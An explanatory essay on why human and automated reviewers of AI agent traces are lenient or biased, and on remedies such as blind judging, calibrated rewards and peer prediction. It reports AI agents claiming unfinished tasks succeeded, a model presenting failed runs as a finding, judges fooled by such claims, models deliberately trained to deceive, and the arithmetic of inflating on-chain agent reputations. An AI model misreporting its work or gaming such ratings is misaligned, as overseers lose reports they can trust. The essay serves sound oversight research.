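Mechanical Turk gives each worker an approval rate, the share of their submissions that employers have accepted. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, call this system "useless now". CloudResearch, which helps researchers run studies on the site, found that these researchers had rejected only 0.5% of 40 million submissions, and that 49% of them had never rejected one. Studies of data quality, however, typically judge 8–12% of responses to be poor.

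On these figures, a high approval rate is weak evidence of good work. If 10% of submissions are poor and every rejected submission is one of them, researchers reject only one poor submission in twenty. Someone who submitted only poor work would keep an approval rate of about 95%, the cutoff researchers use most often.

Researchers have understandable reasons for approving bad work. Checking takes time, standards are unclear, and a rejection may punish someone who tried. Many ethics boards also forbid withholding payment. Managers of trace reviewers have similar reasons, since they can seldom prove a suspicion that a reviewer skimmed a trace.

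*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) tested whether the 95% cutoff still helps. Participants answered a questionnaire containing easy checks, such as 17 − 12 and whether someone diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. In a pilot, the full set of checks excluded 80–85% of workers, with or without the cutoff. The strictest check accepted only the lowest of seven levels of agreement, so it may have excluded some attentive people, but hardly any "master" workers failed the same checks. Amazon chooses masters by monitoring their performance statistically, so a reputation can still identify careful people if it doesn't depend on employers' willingness to reject work.

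Matherly (2019) found in *A panel for lemons?* that approval rates distinguish workers only at the extreme, and so recommends a 99% cutoff instead. That may help for a while, but a stricter cutoff also makes each rejection more damaging to the worker, which gives employers another reason not to reject anyone.

### Giving raters a reason to be frank

One remedy is to make ratings affect the person who gives them. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that gives the workers an employer rates highly first access to that employer's next tasks, so an employer who overrates a bad worker is likely to get that worker again.

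A test of Boomerang involved 35 people with experience of hiring online workers. On average, participants gave the top mark to 15.2 of 21 pieces of work with ordinary ratings and to 8.7 with Boomerang. They then privately picked the best of three workers, ten times. Their ordinary ratings predicted 3.9 of the ten choices and their Boomerang ratings predicted 4.6, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing. Boomerang made ratings more informative, but even frank ratings on a three-point scale left out much of what people thought.

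CloudResearch uses a similar incentive. Researchers can bar a worker from their own future studies without rejecting the finished work, so the worker still gets paid and the researcher benefits from being honest. The company looks for workers whom several researchers have barred, and also runs its own tests and technical checks. Hauser and colleagues, some of whom work for CloudResearch, asked workers what they would pay for a soft drink. Among workers the company had approved, 3% gave an implausible price of more than $20, compared with 19% of those who met the usual approval-rate requirements and 36% of those it had blocked.

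Changing the wording of a scale may help too. In a live test in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, verbal scales with mostly positive options separated good workers from bad ones better than the standard ratings did. Ratings on the verbal scales did not inflate during the test, while ratings on a new numerical scale on the same platform had risen by about 0.3 stars in a similar period.

### Looking competent by agreeing

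Even an accurate record can distort verdicts, because reviewers who want to look competent may hide what they have found. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows how managers who care about their reputations can rationally ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments.

The same reasoning applies to two reviewers, Ana and Ben. Suppose half of all reviewers are good and half are poor, and nobody knows who is which, not even the reviewers themselves. Good reviewers always reach the same finding about a trace, and it is right 90% of the time. Poor reviewers guess. The trace is equally likely to be good or bad, and the employer eventually learns the truth. If the employer takes both verdicts as honest, these are the chances it should assign to Ben being a good reviewer:

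| | Ana was right | Ana was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 66% | 60% |
| Ben was wrong | 7% | 33% |

Being wrong alone is far worse for Ben than being wrong with Ana, because good reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose Ana has passed the trace, Ben finds a problem, and each is equally likely to be right. If Ben flags the trace, his expected reputation is the average of 60% and 7%, or about 33%. If he passes it, his expected reputation is about 50%. So Ben passes the trace, and an employer who understands his position learns nothing from his verdict.

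Scharfstein and Stein thought that experts herd only if the good ones make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, proved that this condition is necessary only in special cases, such as the even odds in the example. Suppose instead that 40% of traces are bad and reviewers' mistakes are independent. Ana's pass and Ben's contrary finding cancel out, so the chance that the trace is good is still 60%. Ben again looks better on average if he passes it.

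The effect can reach Ana too, though she has nobody to copy. An average reviewer in this example is right 70% of the time. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition, Ana will report her finding honestly only if between 30% and 70% of traces are bad. Below 30%, a problem she finds is more likely to be her mistake than the agent's, so passing the trace protects her reputation. In most queues, the share of bad traces is probably well below 30%. Clear proof changes this, because a reviewer who can point to a falsified test result has much more than a 70% chance of being right. Reviewers are therefore most likely to withhold doubtful findings, including ones that a second look might have confirmed.

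Ben might also follow Ana because her verdict is evidence, even if he doesn't care about his reputation. Economists call this statistical herding. It can be sensible for Ben, but it means the next reader doesn't get his independent opinion. Hiding earlier verdicts prevents both kinds of copying, but it doesn't solve Ana's problem, which requires a score that counts a miss more heavily than a false alarm.

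Reputation pushes only some people towards the consensus. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models investment managers and finds conditions under which those with good reputations pay for their own information while those with poor ones copy others. If reviewers behave the same way, a newcomer's agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of having read the traces than an established reviewer's. Organisations that assess AI developers also have reputations to protect, including with the developers they examine.

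### A public reputation system for AI agents

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for recording AI agents' reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, so that agents from different organisations can decide whether to deal with one another. The system went live in January 2026. It gives each agent an identity, which two other registries refer to.

The reputation registry stores clients' feedback as a number. Clients can add labels and link to evidence, such as proof of payment. An earlier draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, limited scores to 0–100 and let clients rate an agent only if the agent authorised it. The deployed version accepts almost any number from anyone except the agent's owner or operator.

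The validation registry is closer to trace review. An agent's owner asks a chosen validator to check a piece of work, and the validator records a result from 0 to 100, with optional evidence. Validators might rerun the job or check a cryptographic proof. The standard leaves others to set validators' pay and penalties, filter out fake clients, and combine feedback into a fair score. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant argued that a built-in deposit would offer little security without a way to settle disputes. Another pointed out that an agent's identity doesn't specify its AI model, so an owner could replace the model and keep the score. Owners can also transfer an identity, which could allow them to sell a good record.

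*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the system on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found more than 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback, but no confirmed use of the validation registry. Most of the agents were placeholders. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain had no proof of payment or link to a task.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
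|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of one piece of feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original funder. This is circumstantial evidence, since one service might legitimately fund many people's accounts. But in the largest groups, reviewers worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Their purpose is less clear, because among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money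 as a result.

Deliberate manipulation would be easy. To raise an average from *m* to a target *t* when scores go up to 100, an attacker has to add

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

perfect scores, rounded up, where *n* is the number of existing ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 88 needs only one more to reach 90. One was also enough for the typical agent on all three chains. Because the registry accepts numbers far outside the usual range, a single rating of about −155,000 could reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. Using the median would prevent that attack, though not a flood of fake ratings.

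These reviewers have almost nothing to lose. The standard's designers expected others to build reputation systems for reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that none existed yet. A reviewer with no reputation at stake has a *V* of zero in the deferred-pay condition, so even certain detection would not make careful feedback worthwhile. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction, limiting each funder's influence, and making feedback more expensive when more money depends on it.

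Blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which proposes limiting how much fraudsters can gain from a false reputation. In its system, each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the payer to the recipient. If honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a group of fraudsters, they can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any time, no matter how many fake identities it creates or how highly they rate one another. The trust behind a payment can be reused after a good outcome but is permanently used up after a bad one. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

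An organisation could limit trace reviewers in a similar way. Newcomers would get only traces that someone else will also read, and could review important traces alone once they had caught enough planted cases. A new account would then gain little from a few flattering ratings.

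## Where automated judges are lenient or biased

Automated judges can make much the same mistakes as human judges, even though they have no wages or reputation at stake. They may take an agent's word that it finished a task instead of looking for proof. Their verdicts can also change depending on who did the work or what the prompt says about consequences.

### Accepting unfinished work

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 27 AI models as judges of agents that operate websites and ordinary computer programs. People wrote roughly 800 tasks for web browsers, Windows, Ubuntu Linux and Android, and agents built on four families of models attempted them. Three annotators separately labelled each trace a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled traces, with 440 successes and 579 failures.

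Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step and saw the last five screenshots, but could not open the program or website to check. Sun and colleagues measured success recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted, and failure recall, the share of failed runs that it rejected. The last column of the table covers the failures among 284 hard traces, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

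| Judge | Success recall | Failure recall | Failure recall on hard traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

Most of the judges were lenient, tending to pass work they should have flagged. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. On the hard traces, the average judge was right 52% of the time. The best was right 69.7% of the time, about what a judge would score by rejecting everything.

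Sun and colleagues also report that accepting incomplete tasks was every judge's most common error and made up at least 48% of its mistakes, but their recall figures contradict this. The strictest judge accepted 73.0% of the successful runs and rejected 92.2% of the failed ones, so it wrongly rejected about 119 runs and wrongly accepted about 45. Accepted failures of all kinds were therefore only about a quarter of its errors. Leniency is common, but some judges wrongly reject more runs than they wrongly accept.

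How much leniency matters depends on the base rate. Suppose only 10 traces in 1,000 are bad and the same recall figures apply. Claude Opus 4.8 would catch about nine of them and raise 88 false alarms, while Qwen3-VL-30B would catch about five and raise two. An organisation with little time to check flags might reasonably prefer the lenient judge, unless a single miss could be disastrous.

The labels also cover only whether the agent did its task, not whether it behaved acceptably, so an agent that completed a task with stolen credentials could count as a success.

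### Why judges miss failed runs

Sun and colleagues tested what the judges relied on by removing parts of the trace. Removing all the text describing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw, or how many, made little difference to accuracy. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's own account than on the screen, so judges pass failed runs that end with a confident claim of success.

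The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning but kept its actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points, so most of the useful text was the list of actions, which is evidence rather than just a claim. But a list of actions can mislead. An agent that clicks "save" and then reports that it saved the file leaves much the same text whether or not an error message appeared. Judges were worst at catching failures that depended on reading the screen.

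Letting the judges think for longer helped the weak ones by a few points and the best ones hardly at all. A vote among the top three beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the three tended to make mistakes on the same traces. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

An automated judge can be lenient even when it detects a fault, because it may count the fault as a strength. Such a judge needs better standards rather than a closer reading of the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge, built on a 2026 model, that rated code quality on a five-point scale. One library contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge praised its error handling as defensive and gave the library 4. In another case, a program kept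 claiming memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1.

### When the prompt mentions consequences

In an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, judges were more lenient when a sentence described what would happen to the model under assessment. The 1,520 responses included safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline ones. A borderline answer might describe how household chemicals react but omit the safety advice. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under four framings, for a total of 18,240 judgments in the full design. One framing mentioned no consequences. In the other three, judges read that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would go to millions of users.

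The largest drop in unsafe verdicts on the safety questions came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. It called 33.1% of one set of borderline answers unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when the prompt said high scores would lead to deployment. The difference is 9.8 percentage points, or about 15 of 150 answers.

This result is odd, because a judge that weighed the consequences should become stricter when a bad model could reach millions of people. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training has made models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. A simpler explanation may be that any extra text would have changed the verdicts. The neutral prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant, and no framing added a similar passage that didn't mention consequences. The experiment therefore shows that the judges were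 sensitive to their prompts, but not that they were protecting the other model.

The typical effect was also much smaller. In the published results, the share of responses called unsafe fell by an average of 2.7 points on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 0.5 points on WildGuard, another safety test, across all judges, framings and types of response. On WildGuard, judges became more lenient in 16 comparisons, became stricter in 13 and did not change in 7. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because judges wrongly called fewer safe answers unsafe.

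Gupta and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning never mentioned the consequences. If so, reading the reasoning would not reveal the bias. But they searched only one judge's reasoning, and only for certain keywords, so they could have missed paraphrases. The search itself may also have failed, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if thousands of passages about harmful requests contained neither word.

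All three judges are old open-weight models, the newest from early 2025. A current model can also respond to stakes in its prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked up more figures after reading that errors were common. But that prompt described the consequences of missing an error, and the model became more careful, so the experiment does not show how current judges react when told what will happen to the model they are assessing.

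### Favouring their own work

Developers often use their own models to judge agents built on the same models, so a preference for familiar work could distort many verdicts. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them, and score one another's answers and their own from 1 to 10. With the names hidden and the order shuffled, most models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did, although several showed no gap or scored their own answers lower.

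A judge can score its own answers higher than other judges do without favouring them. If it gives every answer a 9 and the other judges give its answers an 8 on average, the gap is one point, even though the judge treated its own answers like everyone else's. Margalit and colleagues found large differences in how generous the judges were, and they acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate generosity from self-preference.

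There is better evidence that self-assessment is less informative. On 264 questions about common misconceptions, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores they received from others, but only 0.54 with the scores they gave themselves. This comparison covers only 12 models, but it supports leaving a model's scores for itself out of any ranking.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) notes that most earlier studies used open-ended tasks, such as conversation and summarising, where it is hard to tell bias from a real difference in quality. It therefore uses tasks with checkable answers. The clearest sign of bias would be a judge accepting its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong answers from other models.

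A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI found a related problem in tasks from its own staff's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that recent models preferred their own output to better human work, even though none of the six models tested had met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

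*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This may have been an honest mistake, but a judge that can't recognise such a flaw, whoever made it, could rank the flawed experiment above a sound one.

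Author labels alone seem to affect ratings less than one might expect. *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, on 25 pieces of code whose author labels varied at random. Claude rated code labelled as its own and as Codex's about equally. Codex slightly preferred code labelled as its own to code labelled as Claude's, but both agents gave their highest ratings to code labelled as human-written. Because the code stays the same when the label changes, this test can detect a preference for a label but not for a model's actual style.

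### Hiding consequences and names

The simplest remedy is not to mention in the prompt what will happen to the assessed agent. This takes no extra work, and the judge doesn't need the information. Based on evidence from Gupta and colleagues, this might recover a few percentage points of detection on borderline cases and nothing on many others. They propose blind evaluation but did not test it as a remedy, and a judge may infer the purpose anyway if the trace obviously comes from a safety test. Organisers needn't remove every mention of stakes, since telling the judge the consequences of a missed error may make it check more, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

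Hiding the agent's name also takes little effort. When Margalit and colleagues revealed the models' names, some models' scores rose and others fell, so names can distort a comparison even if judges don't favour themselves. But even with the names hidden, most models rated themselves higher than their peers did, and a judge may recognise its own style. A long trace also contains many clues to the agent's identity, such as the names of tools and folders, and removing them all could destroy evidence about what the agent did.

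An organisation can check whether names affect its judge. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* gives a model identical code under different authors' names and asks whether to merge it or test it first, where each choice has a downside. Swapping names would work on traces too. If the verdict changes with the name, the organisation should remove names from the traces before judging them.

### Using a different model as judge

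A judge from another model family can't favour its own work, and it may be less likely to excuse an agent's choices just because it would have made the same ones. Such bias was a concern when METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the traces of attackers that included copies of the same model. Margalit and colleagues note that when several models rank one another, excluding their scores for themselves isn't quite enough, because a model can still improve its own position by marking down its rivals.

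Switching to a judge from another model family does much less to reduce leniency. The best judges in the *OSReward* test came from different companies but still agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, including on many of the traces they got wrong. Judges from the same family can also differ widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected many good runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly all of them but missed more failures. Measured recall on successful and failed runs is therefore a better guide to choosing a judge than its maker.

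### Requiring proof of completion

Because so many errors involve unfinished tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest telling judges to explicitly verify that tasks are complete. They have not tested this, and Wahi's results suggest that instructions alone may not be enough. Wahi rewrote a lenient judge's instructions four times, with stricter definitions, limits on the scores for known faults and a demand for step-by-step checks. The judge matched the reference score for 25 of 54 code repositories before the rewrites, and for 23 to 25 after each one.

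A fifth change left the scoring rules alone and required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Matches rose from 23 to 28. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that gives its score first will produce reasons to fit it. The change is sensible and takes almost no effort, but a gain of three repositories over the original prompt could easily be chance. Another AI model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with that model rather than with people.

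A stronger version would require the judge to cite, for each part of the task, a tool's output or a screenshot that shows the result, and to flag the trace if it couldn't find one. The agent's own statement wouldn't count as evidence. This rule would probably raise more false alarms, because some successful runs leave no clear evidence in the trace.

Giving judges access to the finished work would reduce that problem. The judges in the *OSReward* test had to infer from text and a few screenshots whether a file existed, whereas a judge with the right tools could open it. Access helps only if the judge uses it, as the misses by Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed. To guard against skipped checks, an organiser can have ordinary software run the most important ones every time and leave the judge to interpret the results.

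An organisation can measure the effect of any remedy far more quickly with an automated judge than with human reviewers. Judging all 1,019 traces with Claude Opus 4.8 cost Sun and colleagues about $100, so a test on 100 planted traces would cost around $10. The organisation should run the test several times, because repeating the same judgment with some randomness in the model's output changed 6–9% of verdicts. If failure recall stays low after changes to the prompt and the evidence, the remaining option is to train the judge itself.

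## Rewarding automated judges for accurate verdicts

Developers usually train a judge with reinforcement learning. The model produces several verdicts on the same case, a formula scores each one, and training makes outputs like those that scored above average more likely. The score takes the place of a human reviewer's pay. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the most common formula gives 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

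Because the judge learns from differences within each group of attempts, it learns nothing from a case if all the attempts score the same. For example, a judge that reads a good trace eight times and passes it every time scores eight 1s, so it doesn't change. The same happens if it passes a bad trace all eight times and scores eight 0s. The developer therefore needs cases that the judge gets right only some of the time.

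### Training on known answers

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained automated judges to pick the better of two chatbot answers. They built 22,000 pairs in which one answer was worse by design, so they didn't have to pay people for labels. For ordinary prompts, an AI model produced the worse answer by altering the question and answering the altered version. For maths problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. The judge saw each pair in both orders and earned a consistency reward only if it chose correctly both times, so it could not earn that reward by always favouring the first answer.

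JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, counts a verdict only if it is right with the two responses shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised the smaller judge's score from 32.3% to 42.0% and the larger one's from 48.6% to 60.0%. But the larger judge's agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Training on clear-cut pairs may do little to improve verdicts on comparisons that depend on taste.

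Ordinary software can also supply known answers. *JURIST* (2026) trains judges of computer code on solutions that a program has already run against tests. For agent traces, planted cases could supply the answers, though again only for known kinds of misbehaviour.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

A judge can earn full reward for a correct verdict reached for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two OpenAI models that compared two sets of advertisements with a 100-character limit. Both models chose the set that a human expert preferred. The stronger model, o3, detected that the other set broke the limit. The weaker one, o3-mini, praised the winner for its emojis and for a heading that claimed the ads were under 100 characters. An agent could fool a judge like o3-mini by writing that all its tests had passed.

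Wang and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another with a reward that multiplied the verdict score by a score for giving the same reasons as human experts. An AI model compared the judge's reasons with the experts'.

| | Before training | Rewarded for the verdict | Rewarded for the verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reasons that the judge also gave | 25% | 21% | 37% |
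| The same, for creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | under 0.1% |

During training, both judges earned similar scores for their verdicts. On two outside tests, the judge that also had to give good reasons did better. At the larger of two model sizes, it averaged 84.6%, compared with 80.3% for the other judge. Some of that gain may come from the extra information in the experts' reasons, which the other judge never received. Rewarding reasons alone did not work, because the judge's verdicts then contradicted its own reasons.

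*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in a judge of mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. The judge could give a flawed proof the right low score, justify it with an invented flaw and still earn the full reward. The team therefore trained a checker to decide whether the stated flaws existed, and multiplied the judge's reward by the checker's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the checker's ratings were used both to train the judge and to measure its improvement, part of the gain may come from the judge learning what the checker accepts.

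The same team also rewarded a model for assessing its own proofs honestly. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. If a proof was worthless, the model could receive a reward of up to 0.24 for saying so and nothing for claiming that the proof was perfect. A similar reward might encourage agents to report their own failures, which would make their traces easier to review.

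Experts' reasons are expensive to collect. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does without them, using AI models to check whether a judge's claims are true of the two answers being compared, cover the important differences, and justify the verdict. A right verdict always ranks above a wrong one, and judgments with the same verdict rank by the quality of their reasons. One judge trained this way scored 52.0% on JudgeBench, a modest gain over the 48.3% scored by a version trained on verdicts alone.

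### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward of 1 or 0 also does not encourage a judge to express doubt. *SanSi* (2026) explains that the expected reward is the probability the model assigns to the right option, and that it is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option. A judge that is 60% sure of a verdict therefore maximises its expected reward by giving that verdict every time, as if it were certain.

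Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence *q* and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. In general, a model that reports its true chance *p* of being right earns an average of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

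Some other proper scoring rules would reward a model for being wrong on purpose. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that was 60% sure of its answer would expect a reward of about −0.07. It would earn 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A choice between "pass" and "flag" avoids this problem, because a judge that doubts one verdict can't be certain that the other is wrong. But a judge that had to name the step where an agent went wrong could get the 0 by naming a step it knew was harmless.

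Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% correctly, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points, the same error it would have had if it claimed certainty every time. With the new reward, it answered 62.1% correctly and its confidence was off by 3 points. The improvement carried over only in part to unfamiliar sets of questions, where the error was 21 points, compared with 46 under the ordinary reward. None of these tests had the model judge other models' work.

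*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the right answer is known, a developer can train the model directly on the scoring rule, without reinforcement learning. *SanSi* compared the two methods and found similar accuracy, with slightly smaller calibration errors from reinforcement learning in all three runs. The choice of scoring formula probably matters more than the choice of training method. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that one published reward uses the unsquared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is not a proper scoring rule.

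A developer can also correct a judge's probabilities after training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems, then used their company's judge as the reward for training a small model. The small model's accuracy on a maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the answer key was used for the reward (76.9%). Random rewards raised it by less than a percentage point. But on problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge gave the small model's answers an average 28% chance of being right, when only 17% were.

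Judges of agent traces would face a similar shift if their training cases contained far more misbehaviour than their ordinary work. Suppose half the traces in training are bad, and the judge learns to state accurate probabilities for that mix. If only 1% of traces in use are bad, a trace that the judge rates 90% likely to be bad has about an 8% chance of being bad. The developer can correct for this with arithmetic, but only if it knows the new base rate.

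### A reward for helping to predict other answers

All these methods need a known answer somewhere. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead apply peer prediction to AI models. Several participant models answer the same question, and one or more judge models score them by making predictions. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the question, the participants' answers and the judge models, and set all scores to zero.
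2. Choose one participant as the source. This round will score its answer.
3. Choose another participant as the target.
4. Choose a judge model, and obtain the probability it gives to the target's answer before and after it reads the source's answer.
5. Add the logarithm of the "after" probability to the source's score, and subtract the logarithm of the "before" probability.
6. Add both logarithms to the judge's own score.
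7. Repeat for every combination of source, target and judge, and return the totals.

The source therefore earns

ln *P*(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln *P*(target's answer).

Suppose three models read a trace in which an agent deleted a log file, and the target reports the deletion. The judge initially gives that report a probability of 20%. An honest source also describes the deletion, which raises the probability to 60% and earns the source ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. A deceptive source claims that the agent only read the file, which lowers the probability to 10% and earns the source ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69.

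In the honest source's round, the judge earns ln 0.2 + ln 0.6, or −2.12. Higher scores are better. As with any proper scoring rule, the judge does best by stating the probabilities it believes. Qiu and colleagues did not use the judges' scores in their experiments because they assumed small judge models would not try to deceive anyone.

Real answers are much longer than this. The judge first sees three other questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how the target tends to write. The researchers then calculate the probability the judge gives to the target's exact text.

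Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Other equilibria can give the same average reward, such as one in which every participant swaps "pass" and "flag" and the judge knows they do this.

Another of their theorems allows beliefs to differ, but only with many participants and judges. Suppose that beliefs about an answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7, that one answer changes the probability of another by at most the same factor, and that the organiser tolerates a gain of 0.1 from lying. For a pass or flag question, keeping the gain within that limit with 95% confidence takes about 1,300 participants and as many judge models. Smaller groups may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

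### Can a weak judge keep a strong model honest?

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to give deceptive answers. To reverse this, they collected answers from four participants, all copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive. They used one judge to score the answers by peer prediction, then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the high-scoring ones. The judge had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped train.

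This restored most of the accuracy lost to deliberate deception. Training on ordinary quality ratings restored less, whether the ratings came from the same tiny judge or from one with 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four participants were honest. The same training also had little effect on a Llama model that had not been taught to deceive, so there is little sign that the method made an ordinary model more truthful.

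Qiu and colleagues also report that peer prediction resists deception better as the gap between judge and participants grows. When participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, ordinary ratings were worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models, while peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger. Their explanation is that a weak judge relies on the source to predict the target's answer more than a capable one does, so an honest source helps it more and a lie does more damage.

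The detailed results are less consistent. A judge with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a model above the deceptive one on 54% of questions when the copies were the same size as the judge, and on 80% when they had 3 billion parameters. But a judge with 7 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 81% of questions when the copies had only 1.5 billion. Another judge, with 3 billion parameters, scored the deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter model higher on 56% of questions.

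Peer prediction was also a poor guide to correctness when the judge was strong. The correlation between an answer's peer prediction score and its correctness was 0.19 with a judge of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The larger judge's ordinary ratings had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. A developer with a capable and trustworthy judge should therefore probably ask it directly whether the answer is good.

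Honest participants also do better when enough of the others are honest. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants earned more than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With a judge of 0.36 billion parameters, honest participants still did better when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

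Robertson and Koyejo measure shared information with a simpler question. They show an AI model two responses and ask whether both seem to come from the same source. Some pairs do, while others concern different documents. The score is

(share of same-source pairs recognised) + (share of different-source pairs recognised) − 1.

If the model recognises 90% of the same-source pairs and 80% of the others, the score is 0.7. If it guesses, the score is 0 on average.

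This measure relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result which implies that rewriting a response without going back to the source can't increase the information it shares with someone else's independent response. An agent that changes "three of twelve tests failed" to "testing went well" removes a detail that another honest report would contain. If the measure is accurate, the agent gains nothing from the change.

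The proof doesn't cover agents that add overlap. An agent could fill its report with every file name in the trace, which would make it easier to match with other reports but no more useful. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this kind of attack.

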